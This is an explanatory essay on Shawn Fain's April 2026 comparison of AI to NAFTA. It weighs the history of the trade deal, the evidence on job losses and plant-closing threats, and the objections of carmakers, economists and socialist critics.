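# Shawn Fain's comparison of AI to NAFTA: the April 2026 speech, the argument and the evidence

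## The April 2026 press conference and the people in it

On Thursday 16 April 2026, Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers (UAW), compared artificial intelligence to the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) at a press conference on Capitol Hill. NAFTA governed trade between the United States, Canada and Mexico from 1994 until a new treaty replaced it in 2020. Fain blamed NAFTA for destroying millions of American jobs "on false promises of shared prosperity", and said that the same corporate interests now wanted workers to accept job losses from AI as a good thing. His lectern bore the words "AI MUST BENEFIT WORKERS", according to *Sanders and Fain warn that AI, like NAFTA, could kill American jobs*, a Detroit News story by Grant Schwab that the Miami Herald also published.

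The comparison has a ready audience in Michigan and the rest of the industrial Midwest, where union leaders and Donald Trump have long blamed NAFTA for job losses. Much of the comparison is disputed. Economists disagree about how many jobs NAFTA eliminated. Haglund (2026) reported in *Artificial intelligence is the UAW's latest life-threatening crisis* that carmakers say AI-guided robots will make their workers more productive and take over some of the most dangerous tasks.

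Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, a left-wing independent, led the event. The fullest list of speakers, from the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), includes six union leaders: Fain, AFT president Randi Weingarten, Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO (the main federation of US unions), Becky Pringle of the National Education Association (NEA), Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants and Jamie Brown of National Nurses United.

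They spoke for a large part of organised labour. Shuler's federation has 65 unions with nearly 15 million workers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). The NEA, the country's largest teachers' union, has 2.8 million members, according to Sparks's *NEA's Outgoing President Reflects on a Turbulent Tenure* (2026). The AFT has 1.8 million, according to Education Week (2026). These numbers cannot be added together because the AFT and the UAW both belong to the AFL-CIO.

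### What the speakers meant by AI and what they asked for

At the press conference, "AI" meant both software that does office work, such as programming, accounting or answering customers, and machinery that AI steers. Shapero called the machinery "physical AI" in a story for The Hill, *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*. Sanders gave examples of it in a Fox News op-ed, *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, including driverless taxis in ten cities, driverless lorries on Texas highways, and the robots that Amazon and Tesla want to put into warehouses and factories.

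General Motors installed the first industrial robot at a New Jersey parts plant in 1961, as Haglund recalls. Robots of that kind repeat a programmed motion. AI lets a machine respond to what its sensors detect, so it can do work that people had to do because the older robots couldn't. Fain has warned that car plants could end up running largely without human workers. Industry insiders cited in FOX 2 Detroit's *AI in the auto industry* said that carmakers have already used AI for at least a decade in quality inspection, troubleshooting and maintenance.

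Sanders opened by calling for a moratorium on new AI data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems, until Congress enacts safeguards. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill in March to impose the moratorium. He asked how the country could "throw millions of people out on the street" with no plan for what came next.

Fain asked for things a union can bargain over. He wanted workers to have the right to negotiate how AI affects their jobs, according to Development Docket's *Sanders and UAW's Fain Call for AI Moratorium* (2026), a newsletter's summary of a Detroit Free Press story. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* reports that he also demanded a "fair share" of the profits and reminded people that he had been pressing for a 32-hour working week. He wants no loss of pay with the shorter week.

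Weingarten instead wanted Congress to write the rules. "Why should we be doing this contract by contract," she asked, when the problem was national? She faulted the Trump administration both for failing to set any rules and for trying to stop the states from setting their own. Much of her case was about children. In *The Race Around AI*, her account of her demands, she asked Congress to make sure that teachers and not robots stand in front of classrooms. She also wrote that she did not want to ban AI. Her union has a stake in the technology, since it helps run an AI training academy for teachers with $23 million from a partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. She took a harder line on schools in May, when Education Week reported that she had called for them to cut back pupils' use of digital technology across the board and to restrict AI tools aimed at pupils.

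Pringle also spoke only about the classroom. In March, First Lady Melania Trump had appeared at the White House beside a humanoid robot and suggested that such a machine might one day teach. "AI robots cannot replace human teachers," Pringle told the press conference. But in a statement the NEA (2026) issued in March, she had also said that AI can enhance teaching if schools use it appropriately and safely.

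Shuler wanted both protections against AI and automation in union contracts and comprehensive safeguards from Congress. She called the race to deploy AI without protections for people "reckless and dangerous". Nelson took the hardest line of the day, saying, "We're not going to take one step forward until regulation is in place." Read literally, that would make regulation a condition of any further use of AI in her members' work.

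Brown made the nurses' case at the AFL-CIO's convention in June, saying that the billionaires behind the new technology had every interest in "de-skilling and replacing us" (Axios, *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*, 2026). A month later, her union was campaigning in North Carolina for a statewide halt to data centres and for enforceable guarantees that nurses, doctors and patients make the decisions about care, according to National Nurses United (2026).

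The speakers' unions differ in how much they can rely on contracts, though the AFT's account has every speaker agreeing that the issue is too big to leave to "piecemeal contract fights". A teachers' union deals with thousands of school districts, and a national rule would spare it from fighting the same battle in each. The UAW deals with a few very large employers and can stop their production lines, so the contract is a strong tool for Fain, and he asked for more to bargain over as well as for laws. Not all of the unions behind the speakers wanted what Sanders wanted. Shuler told Punchbowl News in June that she favoured guardrails and opposed a moratorium, according to The Real News Network, and the building trades want the construction work.

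### How the press covered it

Detroit outlets focused on the NAFTA comparison. The Detroit News put it in the headline and quoted Fain at length, and FOX 2 Detroit used it to introduce a report on AI in car plants. National coverage gave more space to Sanders. Shapero discussed the event alongside AI executives' forecasts about the end of office jobs and mentioned Fain's comparison near the end. Axios concentrated on the unions' hostility to "AI oligarchs" and did not mention NAFTA.

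The Detroit News also reported that on the same Thursday Stellantis, which owns Chrysler and is one of the three companies Fain bargains with in Detroit, announced a five-year AI partnership with Microsoft. Development Docket reported that the partnership includes more than 100 planned projects, and that LaShawn English, a UAW regional director, had already arranged a workshop for members on 25 April about AI's threat to manufacturing jobs.

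The quotations are fairly consistent across sources. The Detroit News and The Hill quote Fain's sentence about "greedy corporate power brokers" identically. Weingarten's remarks vary slightly in form but not in meaning. Axios reports Weingarten asking Congress and the administration, in a single sentence, to put people first and to keep human beings in charge, while her union's account presents these as separate statements.

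Some of the secondary coverage calls for more care. Development Docket's headline has Fain calling for a moratorium, but the article attributes the bill to Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez and quotes Fain only on the right to negotiate. TechRadar's *'Go to hell'* calls the event a rally and takes its title from a statement that Sanders released with an online video. It also gives Tesla's target as 100 million robots a year, while Sanders's op-ed gives 1 million. In June, the Miami Herald's *UAW's Shawn Fain warns of AI threat*, another Detroit News story, placed Ocasio-Cortez beside Fain in Washington in April, but the lists of speakers from April do not include her.

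### The UAW and Shawn Fain

The UAW, founded in 1935, is formally the United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America, but its members now also include people who work in higher education, health care and casinos (Michigan Public, 2023). The union has 400,000 members, according to the Reuters report *UAW President Shawn Fain declares victory in race for second term* (Hall, 2026). Haglund estimates that it represents about 150,000 workers at the Detroit Three: General Motors, Ford and Stellantis. Most UAW members therefore work elsewhere, and those at universities deal more with office AI than with robots.

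Fain narrowly won the presidency in 2023, in the union's first election in which members voted directly for their top officers. A few months later he led a strike against all three Detroit companies at once, so none could wait for another to settle first. The union had usually reached a deal with one company and used it as the pattern for the other two. The resulting contracts raised wages by more than 25% over about four years, restored cost-of-living adjustments and ended wage tiers, under which newer workers earned less for the same job.

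Fain won again in October 2026. With eight of the union's nine regions counted, he had more than two-thirds of the vote against five opponents, and his nearest rival had 14% (Feliz Leon, 2026, *Shawn Fain's Victory in United Auto Workers Elections*). The union's own notice set the swearing-in for 16 October, for a four-year term (Mayhugh, 2026, *Unofficial Results of the 2026 UAW International Officer Election*). Turnout was very low. The World Socialist Web Site's *UAW election debacle* (2026) calculates that more than 90% of members did not vote and that Fain had the support of 6% of the membership. The outlet is a bitter opponent of Fain, and its description of the abstention as a boycott is an interpretation, but its arithmetic is consistent with a two-thirds share of a turnout of about 9%.

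Fain's new term runs through the next negotiations with the Detroit Three, in 2028. The UAW is already urging members to strike that spring, when the current contracts expire. Fain wants pensions restored for all workers, and the union expects protections against AI and automation to be a central demand. Hall reported that the companies will enter the talks after facing tariff costs, higher raw material prices and an expensive retreat from electric vehicles.

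Fain's position on trade does not fully match either party's. He has sharply criticised much of what Trump does, but in an April 2025 video address he defended the president's tariffs on imported cars and parts, as Michigan Public reported in *"We don't need to trust Donald Trump," UAW president says* (2025). After the midterm elections of November 2026, Trump singled Fain out for praise at a White House press conference, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *In post-election press conference, Trump hails UAW, Teamsters support* (2026). So when Fain brings up NAFTA, he is talking about a current policy question on which he has taken a side, and doing so has somewhat hurt his standing among his allies on the left.

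### NAFTA, the vote of 1993 and the USMCA

NAFTA removed nearly all tariffs between the three countries, some immediately and others over as long as fifteen years. A car could cross a border duty-free only if at least 62.5% of its cost came from within the three countries. The agreement's other main provisions protected investors. Each government promised to treat companies from the other two countries as well as its own and to compensate them for any property it seized. A company that thought a government had broken these promises could take it to international arbitration instead of relying on the local courts. A carmaker could therefore build a plant in Mexico, where wages were far lower, with legal protection for the investment, and ship the cars to American buyers without paying duty.

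The Republican administration of George H. W. Bush negotiated NAFTA, and his Democratic successor, Bill Clinton, added side agreements on labour and the environment and took it to Congress. The House of Representatives passed the implementing bill on 17 November 1993 by 234 votes to 200. Republicans supported it by 132 to 43, while Democrats opposed it by 156 to 102 and the one independent voted against it. The Senate passed the bill three days later by 61 to 38, with Democrats almost evenly split.

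Sanders, then Vermont's only member of the House, was the one independent. He has campaigned on that vote since. In the Sanders campaign's *Clinton Should Commit to Stopping Job-Killing Trade Deals* (2016), his policy director recalled him on picket lines against NAFTA while Hillary Clinton supported it. His Fox News op-ed draws much the same parallel as Fain's speech. Sanders writes that corporate America promised in the 1990s that free trade would create millions of jobs and raise wages, and that the public has "heard this story before".

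The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which the first Trump administration negotiated, replaced NAFTA on 1 July 2020. It kept most trade between the three countries free of tariffs but tightened the conditions for cars. The share of a car's value that must come from North America rose to 75%, and 40% of the value (45% for a pickup truck) must come from plants that pay an average of at least $16 an hour. The wage rule was meant to favour American and Canadian factories over Mexican ones. The treaty also narrowed investors' right to arbitration and set up a procedure for complaints against individual factories that deny workers their union rights.

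These changes did not satisfy the UAW. The USMCA came up for review in July 2026, less than three months after the April press conference. Just before the review, the union called for a trade deal that served workers or no deal at all (Harrison, 2026, *United Auto Workers indict 'free' trade*).

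## Fain's argument that AI is repeating NAFTA

Fain spent only a few sentences on NAFTA at the April press conference, but they contain a complete argument. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Politicians and companies sold NAFTA to workers with promises of jobs, higher living standards and retraining for anyone who lost out.
2. NAFTA instead destroyed millions of jobs and thousands of communities.
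3. The same kind of corporate decision-makers now tell workers that AI will be good for them.
4. AI could take the jobs that trade left.
5. So AI on these terms is a "nonstarter".

According to the Miami Herald, Fain rejects AI if its only purpose is to "finish the job" that NAFTA and other "bad trade deals" began. He argues mostly from experience. Workers trusted a promise that failed, so they should want guarantees before they trust a similar one. This argument can hold even if AI and trade affect the economy quite differently, but it requires that the old promise was actually made and that the people making the new one are no more trustworthy than those who made the old one.

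### The promises made for NAFTA

Clinton made the best-known promise in *Remarks on Signing the North American Free Trade Agreement Implementation Act* (1993), saying on 8 December that NAFTA would create 200,000 American jobs "by 1995 alone". He had grown more confident over the autumn. In September he had said he believed the agreement would create that many jobs, and in November, in *Remarks on Signing the Message Transmitting Proposed NAFTA Legislation to the Congress* (1993), he called the number an estimate.

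Fain remembers a promise of "millions of jobs", which is at least ten times the official figure of 200,000. The closest statement is in Clinton's *Remarks at the Signing Ceremony for the Supplemental Agreements* (1993), where he predicted a million jobs in five years. The White House withdrew that number the same day. Press secretary Dee Dee Myers blamed a staff error and went back to 200,000 "export-related" jobs in two years, a count that does not subtract jobs lost to imports. Clinton admitted in the same speech that some jobs would be lost, but he thought the gains would far outnumber the losses. He said that 18 of 19 serious economic studies had concluded there would be no job loss.

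Fain remembers the promises about living standards and retraining more accurately. Clinton spoke in September of trade that "pulls everybody up", and in December he told NAFTA's opponents that its gains "will be your gains, too". One researcher who has studied NAFTA's effects recalled in an interview with the American Economic Association that nearly all economists supported the agreement and expected it to be good for virtually everybody after a little time for adjustment. Clinton also promised legislation the next year to turn unemployment insurance into a system of "reemployment and job retraining" for workers who lost their jobs. The main programme for workers displaced by trade failed to reach many of the people it was meant for, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026).

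In the December speech, Clinton also said that rising productivity was itself a source of insecurity, because it very often means that "fewer people can produce more". He argued that if American factories could make more with the same workers, they needed more customers, and that exports to Mexico would help provide them. The White House therefore promoted NAFTA partly as a remedy for the kind of job loss that Fain now expects from AI.

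### Fain's account of what followed

Fain's "millions of jobs" is also the most contested part of his account of the damage. *Trade and the American Dream* (2026), a white paper on NAFTA and its successor by his own union, the UAW, attributes nearly 700,000 lost jobs by 2010 to the trade deficit with Mexico. It reaches a figure above four million only by counting all the manufacturing jobs the country has lost since 1993.

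Fain has stronger support for saying that the damage spread beyond the factories. *Trading Goods for Lives*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, found that death rates rose in the areas most exposed to NAFTA and stayed higher for 15 years, especially among working-age men. It also compared NAFTA with other local downturns and found that deaths rose where manufacturing jobs disappeared but fell where other kinds of jobs did. If that pattern held for AI, robots in car plants would be a greater threat to health than software in offices, though nobody can yet check this.

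Fain also blamed NAFTA for an angry working class "ready to burn it all down". Voting records support a milder claim. *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals*, a study in the American Economic Review, compared counties that had depended on industries vulnerable to NAFTA with other counties. Voters in the vulnerable counties turned away from Bill Clinton's Democratic Party after the agreement took effect, and the shift was larger among white voters, especially men and people without a college degree.

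Fain's claim that NAFTA gave the country "the Rust Belt" is too simple. Midwestern factories were closing in large numbers well before NAFTA took effect in 1994, and people were already using the name in the 1980s. In his foreword to the UAW white paper, Fain writes that union membership was declining by that decade and that free trade "finally killed" the American Dream, which is easier to defend than the Rust Belt claim.

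### The people making the promises now

Fain said that "the same greedy corporate power brokers" who wanted NAFTA are now promoting AI. This is true of General Motors, one of the companies he bargains with. More than 2,700 companies and trade associations joined the business lobby for NAFTA, according to the UAW, and GM led its campaign in Michigan. GM has also wanted to automate its plants for decades. In the 1980s its chief executive, Roger Smith, spent a reported $90 billion on robots and other automation, and turned an axle plant in Saginaw into a test factory staffed only by people who watched over the robots and computers, as Haglund recounts.

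The description "the same" is much less true of the technology companies. Axios reported that Sanders, at the press conference, named Musk, Zuckerberg, Bezos and Ellison as the men who want to replace human workers. Of the four, only Larry Ellison, of the software company Oracle, was running a large business when Congress voted on NAFTA. "The same" makes more sense if it means people in the same position, the executives and investors who will collect most of the gains and bear few of the losses.

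The promises also differ. NAFTA's supporters said it would create more jobs than it destroyed, while some of the people building AI predict enormous losses. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate as much as half of entry-level office jobs, and Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman suggested in February that it could replace all office work within 18 months, according to Shapero. Fain's wording allows for this difference. He accused the power brokers of wanting workers to believe that killing jobs "will be a good thing", so the promise he distrusts is that everyone will share in the proceeds. OpenAI has made a similar promise by proposing a public fund that would invest in AI companies and pay the returns to citizens.

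Fain did not explain in April why AI would reach the jobs that trade had spared. One plausible reason is that machines can replace workers without moving the work. Trade took work that people abroad could do more cheaply, but much of what remained has to be done near the customer, is protected by a tariff, or would cost too much to move.

Fain's argument raises a problem for the union's own trade policy. The UAW wants carmakers to build one car in the United States for each car they sell there or pay a 25% tariff, and it expects the extra production to bring many more jobs. But the quota would be based on where companies build their cars and parts, so a plant with very few workers could satisfy it. If Fain is right about AI, it could eliminate the jobs even if the union got everything it wants on trade.

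### The threat to leave and the threat to automate

Besides blaming NAFTA for lost jobs, the UAW argues that the agreement strengthened "the mere threat to close a factory". Afterwards, union members asked for less, and workers without a union were afraid to form one. Employers could use the threat to lower wages even in plants that never closed.

Suppose, for example, that a plant's workers cost $50 million a year more than the same workforce would cost in Mexico, and that moving would cost the company the equivalent of $60 million a year in tariffs, transport, disruption and risk. The company stays, and the union can win up to another $10 million a year before moving becomes cheaper. If a treaty then abolishes the tariffs and protects the company's investment, and the cost of moving falls to $45 million, the company would save $5 million a year by moving. The workers may well accept a pay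 cut to keep the plant, and because they keep their jobs, no count of jobs lost to NAFTA will include them. The union puts actual average pay at $5.70 an hour for Mexican car workers and $35.30 for American ones.

Kate Bronfenbrenner, a labour researcher at Cornell University, gathered evidence on such threats for the commission set up under NAFTA's labour agreement. For *We'll Close! Plant Closings, Plant-Closing Threats, Union Organizing and NAFTA* (1997), she drew random samples of American organising campaigns from 1993 to 1995 and surveyed the lead organisers. The organisers reported on 376 campaigns that went to a vote, and employers had threatened to close the plant in half of them. Employers made such threats in 62% of campaigns in manufacturing and other industries that can move, compared with 36% in industries that mostly can't, such as health care and construction.

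More than one employer in ten threatened to move to Mexico. During a UAW campaign at ITT Automotive in Michigan, the company parked 13 lorry trailers of shrink-wrapped machinery in front of the plant, with bright pink signs reading "Mexico Transfer Job".

Unions won 33% of the votes where employers made threats and 40% overall. If both figures cover the same elections, unions must have won about 47% where there was no threat. Unions that won and then faced closure threats during talks on a first contract got a contract 40% of the time, 19 percentage points below the overall rate.

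The numbers fit the UAW's account, with some reservations. They come from union organisers, who had reason to remember threats and to blame defeats on them. Employers may also have made more threats where the union was already weak. Bronfenbrenner had no earlier figure for threats, so her study can't establish that NAFTA made them more common. She did have one for closures. Employers shut all or part of the workplace after 15% of union victories, about three times the rate researchers had found for the late 1980s. She took this as a sign that NAFTA had made employers bolder, though the 15% is only 17 workplaces out of 112. A follow-up study found threats in 51% of campaigns in 1998 and 1999, according to Multinational Monitor, so the overall rate had barely changed. *Uneasy Terrain*, the report of that study, found that 14% of campaigns in the more mobile industries involved a direct threat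 to move abroad, most often to Mexico.

All of this concerns workers who were trying to form a union or win a first contract. For established unions, the UAW relies on individual cases such as John Deere, whose workers won a strike in 2021. The company has since cut more than 2,000 jobs in Illinois and Iowa while investing in Mexico. The union thinks Deere "wanted to hit back", but the order of events can't prove that. However, the UAW's own 2023 strike against the Detroit Three won large raises despite three decades of free trade with Mexico. It also won a promise from Stellantis to reopen its plant in Belvidere, Illinois, though workers there were still waiting for the first new car in early 2026.

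A threat to automate could work in the same way, with robots taking the place of the Mexican plant in the example above. Once the robots cost less per year than the workers they would replace, the company can cite their price in bargaining, and the union has to take the threat seriously even if the company never buys a robot. This parallel is an inference from the union's reasoning about trade. Fain does not draw it in the published accounts of his speeches, and the UAW does not mention AI in its account of what NAFTA did.

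If the inference is right, automation may be harder to resist than the threat of moving to Mexico. A company that moves has to close a plant, which is expensive and public, but it can automate one workstation at a time without announcing a closure. Each machine may also slightly weaken the next strike, because a strike hurts a company only to the extent that production depends on the strikers. But the threat of automation is credible only if the machines work. Haglund recalls that Roger Smith's robots at GM's Hamtramck plant painted each other instead of the cars.

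### The terms on which Fain would accept AI

Fain objects to who decides how companies use AI and to who gets the money. He illustrated the first objection by quoting the UAW's *Constitution of the International Union* (2022), which warns against making the worker "an adjunct to the tool, rather than its master". "We will not have our dignity robbed," he said, according to Shapero's report. A worker who uses a robot to lift a heavy part, and can stop it, is still its master, but one who feeds parts to a machine at a speed set by software has become its adjunct, even if the job still exists and pays the same.

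A company could therefore keep every job and still fail Fain's test. AI could also pass it, if workers had a say in how the plant adopted it and received a share of the gains, either as pay or as the shorter working week he has long wanted.

He developed the point about money in his keynote speech to the UAW's convention in Detroit on 16 June 2026. He told about 900 delegates that productivity had soared, partly thanks to AI, and that wages had not kept up. "That's theft," he said, according to *UAW convention delegates told labor movement is 'at a crossroads'* (Belanger, 2026). The Miami Herald reported him as saying that AI had to be stopped if companies kept using it as "an accessory to that crime", but that in a just society workers who created more value would see more of the benefit. The word "accessory" fits the evidence, because American car workers' real wages fell by roughly 30%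 between 1993 and 2023, by the UAW's figures, and almost all of that happened before carmakers had anything like today's AI.

The demand to share productivity gains through wages is in some tension with the warning that AI will finish the job. Higher wages help people who still have jobs, but not people who have lost theirs or a town whose automated plant has no payroll. Fain seems to have two futures in mind. In one, carmakers need hardly any workers. In the other, which he described in June, a "dwindling number" of workers use AI to work "harder, faster, and longer hours", usually for less money. Bargaining is a better answer to the second future than to the first.

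### "A fight for humanity"

In his June speech, Fain repeated the April argument almost word for word and then widened it. He called AI and humanoid robots a "profound threat" to more than jobs and said, "We are in a fight for humanity." He also said that "the rainy day is now" and that the union had to respond faster.

Fain offered no bargaining demands or policy plans with this argument, and neither did Liz Shuler when she raised AI at the convention the day before. The Miami Herald reported that much of his address sounded like a campaign speech, and the union's election was only months away. The UAW's own summary of the day (2026) focused on strike pay and organising and did not mention AI.

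One idea in the speech bears on the threat effect. Fain said he dreamed of a union that would strike Ford to settle a dispute at a university. An employer that can move or automate a workplace has more bargaining power there, but that advantage would shrink if the union could strike elsewhere, at a plant that still needs its workers.

### Others who have made the comparison

Fain seems to have begun discussing AI in his speeches only recently. In *President Fain's remarks from April 10 Livestream*, from 2025, he told members that they were living through "two massive transformations", by which he meant changes in global trade and American politics. Early in 2026, he set out an agenda of wages, pensions, health care and time off at the union's political conference, according to People's World's *UAW's Fain sets agenda for political activists*. So he was already asking for more time off before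 he gave AI as a reason for it.

Others were comparing AI to the economic upheaval of the 1990s at about the same time. The day before the press conference, Fortune published *I was a government official in the 1990s and watched the economy* (Flynn, 2026). Maria Flynn, a former Labor Department official who now runs a workforce charity, writes that the economy turned upside down then, and she thinks it is happening again. Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, has written a series of articles asking whether AI is the new NAFTA. But he told the podcaster Aaron Renn, in Renn's *AI Is the New NAFTA*, that he expects AI to hit knowledge workers first. If he is right, the UAW's university members are at more risk in the near term than its car workers.

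The version closest to Fain's is Reframing America's *A.I. is the New NAFTA*, a newsletter essay that advises Democrats on how to talk to voters. It uses NAFTA as shorthand for the whole change from families that could live on one wage to families that need two, and concedes that the agreement may not deserve all the blame. Some people believe robots did more of the damage than trade, which the essay argues would only strengthen the parallel with AI. If they are right, Fain's warning about machines is stronger, but his claim that NAFTA destroyed the jobs is weaker.

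## The case against the comparison

Fain's opponents come from different ends of politics and make different arguments. Carmakers and the analysts who follow them defend the robots. Economists who favour open trade dispute his history and his forecast. Socialists in and around the UAW share most of his grievances but think he misplaces the blame.

### Carmakers: a plant that does not automate loses its work

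Carmakers argue that refusing new machinery would not save jobs for long, because rivals that adopted it would cut their costs and win over buyers. Sam Fiorani, a vice president at the research firm AutoForecast Solutions, made this case in the Miami Herald's *Automakers and workers face existential fight over robots, future*, published in the week of the UAW's June convention. He said that carmakers sell in a global market and that a company that holds back on automation gives an advantage to someone else. He thought it unfortunate that automation would mean "in some cases, fewer humans on the assembly line".

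He is thinking mainly of Chinese rivals. Low-cost producers such as BYD can build far more cars than China buys, enough for over half of estimated world demand, according to Brookings, and BYD is already the fourth-largest seller in Mexico. High tariffs and a ban on Chinese vehicle software keep these cars out of the United States, but the Detroit Three still face non-union rivals there. Non-union production has nearly two-thirds of the market, according to Rinberg (2026), in *The UAW Needs a Strategy for the Future of Manufacturing*.

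Whether automation saves jobs on balance depends on how many sales a plant would lose without it. Suppose a plant employs 3,000 people and builds 300,000 cars a year, and new robots let it build each car with a fifth less labour. If output stays the same, 600 jobs disappear. The carmakers are right if the plant would otherwise have lost more than a fifth of its sales, because then more than 600 jobs would have gone anyway. To keep all 3,000 workers after automating, the plant would have to sell 375,000 cars. Neither GM nor Fiorani offered such numbers for a real plant.

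The companies also say the machines make the work better. GM has been installing cobots, collaborative robots that work beside people without a safety cage. Its spokesman Kevin Kelly told the Miami Herald that the company uses them "alongside our team" to improve safety and ergonomics while keeping the plant "flexible and competitive".

Cheryl Thompson, a consultant who spent 31 years at Ford and began there in the skilled trades, sees an opportunity for the people who install and repair machinery. She told FOX 2 Detroit that new and refitted plants will all use AI and that "we need skilled trades to make that happen". She wants companies to teach workers how the technology makes their jobs easier, and she expects workers to ask whether it will bring them more pay, a career ladder and a say in decisions. Her argument is good for electricians and toolmakers but weaker for assembly-line workers,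 who far outnumber them and can't all move into those trades.

Fiorani said cobots could prolong assembly jobs because by definition they work with humans, but "eventually, robots will replace human beings on assembly lines all around the world." Fain's forecast is close to this, but the two men disagree about whether a union can do anything about it, and whether trying would only make the job losses come sooner.

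Fain could answer that the advantage cancels out if every carmaker automates, because none of them gains on the others and all of them need fewer workers. "Everybody is working in that direction," Fiorani said. Fain could add that workers heard a similar argument about competitiveness in 1993, when, according to Brookings, Clinton said NAFTA would help North America compete with Europe and Asia. The Detroit companies went on to lose market share at home, in the region and worldwide.

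Fain has already given a third answer, about money. On 20 October 2026 GM announced that it would buy back another $20 billion of its own shares, which returns cash to shareholders. In a statement published that day (UAW, 2026), Fain called buybacks "legalized mass looting" and said that GM was investing only half as much in factories and equipment. He implied that a company that can afford this is not fighting for survival. But the $20 billion is a multiyear authorisation, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *General Motors announces $20 billion share buyback for Wall Street* (2026), and Fain did not say what period his investment figure covers, so the ratio may make his case look stronger than it is. His demand also has a weakness, because if GM did put the money into its factories, it would probably spend much of it on robots.

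### Economists: the wrong history and the wrong forecast

Economists on the left as well as the right object to Fain's history. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, has written that lower tariffs were "not a significant driver" of the trade flows that held down pay for workers without degrees. It holds that domestic policy choices did much more to suppress most workers' wages. NAFTA also protected companies' investments in Mexico, so these arguments do not clear the agreement altogether, but they weaken the case for putting a treaty at the centre of the story.

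A Brookings chapter attributes some of the job losses in the car industry to uncompetitive products and processes. American carmakers would have lost some customers to better cars even if Congress had rejected NAFTA in 1993. But the chapter also supports Fain, finding that car production in the United States did not expand under NAFTA and that Mexican wages did not catch up.

Another objection is that Fain generalises from places that suffered badly to the whole country. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) makes this point about the China shock, the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports, especially after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. AEI accepts that research on the shock found "real pain in America's industrial heartland" but says it is a mistake to draw conclusions about national employment from that finding. It expects AI's effects to be similarly mixed,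 with some jobs lost and many changed, so people will be able to find examples to support any conclusion.

The economists' optimism about AI rests on a mechanism that The Washington Times (2026) described in a January opinion piece. When a machine makes a product cheaper to produce, its price falls, and buyers spend the savings on other things, which other people have to make. If automation took $1,000 off the price of a car, a million buyers would have $1 billion more to spend, and some of it would pay wages in restaurants, clinics or building firms. The piece cites a committee of activists who warned President Johnson in 1964 that machines were outpacing people. By the 1980s, computers had created new industries, such as software, and employment had grown.

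The activists' mistake is easy to repeat. A forecast built from a list of today's occupations can count the jobs that might disappear but not those that do not exist yet, so it will lean towards loss. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, says that AI will "more than replace jobs lost today", as Fortune (2026) reported. He bases this on the China shock, after which, he says, new industries and stronger businesses appeared.

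Several writers have applied this reasoning to Sanders. In October 2025 his staff produced a Senate HELP Committee report, *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, which warned that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, a number the staff reached partly by asking ChatGPT. The Lexington Institute's *Senator Sanders’ Doom Campaign on AI and Jobs* objects that the report predicts the automation of 89% of fast-food jobs and 47% of trucking jobs without considering what new work might follow. It points out that America once had hundreds of thousands of telephone operators and that the economy replaced those jobs. The institute also opposes Sanders's proposed "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers with machines, which it regards as a penalty on innovation.

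A more basic problem with the 100 million figure is that a machine can take over some of a job's many tasks without ending the job. Estimates of how many jobs are endangered therefore depend on the share of tasks the forecaster uses as a threshold. *AI versus the China Shock*, by the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, puts less than 1% of the workforce in occupations where AI could replace 90% of the tasks. If the threshold is half of the tasks, the share is close to a quarter, which is still well short of 100 million people.

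Other replies concern who gets the gains. The Sanders report says that since 1973 productivity has risen by 150% and profits by more than 370%, while the average worker's real pay has fallen by nearly $30 a week. *Bernie Sanders’ Worker Dystopia* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that promotes innovation, calls the chart behind this claim inaccurate. Its subtitle describes Sanders' world as one where people never lose a job and never get a raise. Comparisons of productivity and pay depend on the measure of inflation and on whether pay includes benefits such as health insurance. Rinehart's *Senator Sanders’ AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality* (2025) disputes the report's prediction that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor. Both replies also apply to Fain, because he calls the gap between productivity and wages theft.

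Fain could accept nearly all of the economists' history of technology and still object, because the new jobs mostly went to other people, often in other places. Telephone operators, for example, did not become software engineers. Total employment can rise while a car town never recovers. The mechanism also depends on carmakers passing their savings on to buyers. If they keep the savings and buy back shares, the extra spending comes from shareholders, who may not live or spend anywhere near the plant.

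Fain could also point out that "new jobs will come" is the sort of promise he warned about. Even Jamie Dimon, chief executive of the bank JPMorgan, said in an appearance with Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the promise to reskill factory workers after NAFTA "didn't work", according to another article in Fortune (2026).

Some economists and writers on the left agree with Fain about trade. Andrée, de la Cueva and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing North American Trade*, argue that NAFTA hurt workers in all three countries, although they think Trump's erratic tariffs are making things worse. Guastella (2025), in *Shawn Fain Is Right. America Needs to Rethink Trade*, goes further and sees no way out of the present trade system without some protectionism.

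The economists have the stronger argument on one point, permanent mass unemployment. Warnings that machines would cause it have a long record of being wrong, and Fain's talk of AI wiping out "the rest of the jobs" is another such warning. His narrower claim, that the people who lose will not be the people who gain, does not depend on that warning.

### Socialists: the employers did it, and the union signed

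The critics furthest to Fain's left think he is too easy on the companies. Two days before the April press conference, White (2026) wrote in *UAW President Shawn Fain unveils “Stand Up Slate” for 2026 election* that "the capitalist system itself" causes job losses, not "broken trade policies". White says that when production became global in the 1980s and 1990s, the unions stopped resisting and helped employers become more competitive. UAW membership has fallen by nearly three-quarters since 1979, when it was 1.5 million.

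On this account, NAFTA and AI are both means by which owners cut the cost of labour, so blaming the treaty excuses the people who used it. Will Lehman, a socialist who works at Mack Trucks and ran against Fain for the union presidency in 2026, adds that blaming trade sets American workers against Canadian and Mexican ones. "Divide-and-conquer nationalism is the oldest weapon in the bosses' arsenal," he said in a statement that White quotes. Lehman does fear AI, though. At the candidates' debate in July, he warned that companies meant to use AI and automation for "a global jobs massacre", according to the World Socialist Web Site's *UAW presidential debate reveals class divide* (2026).

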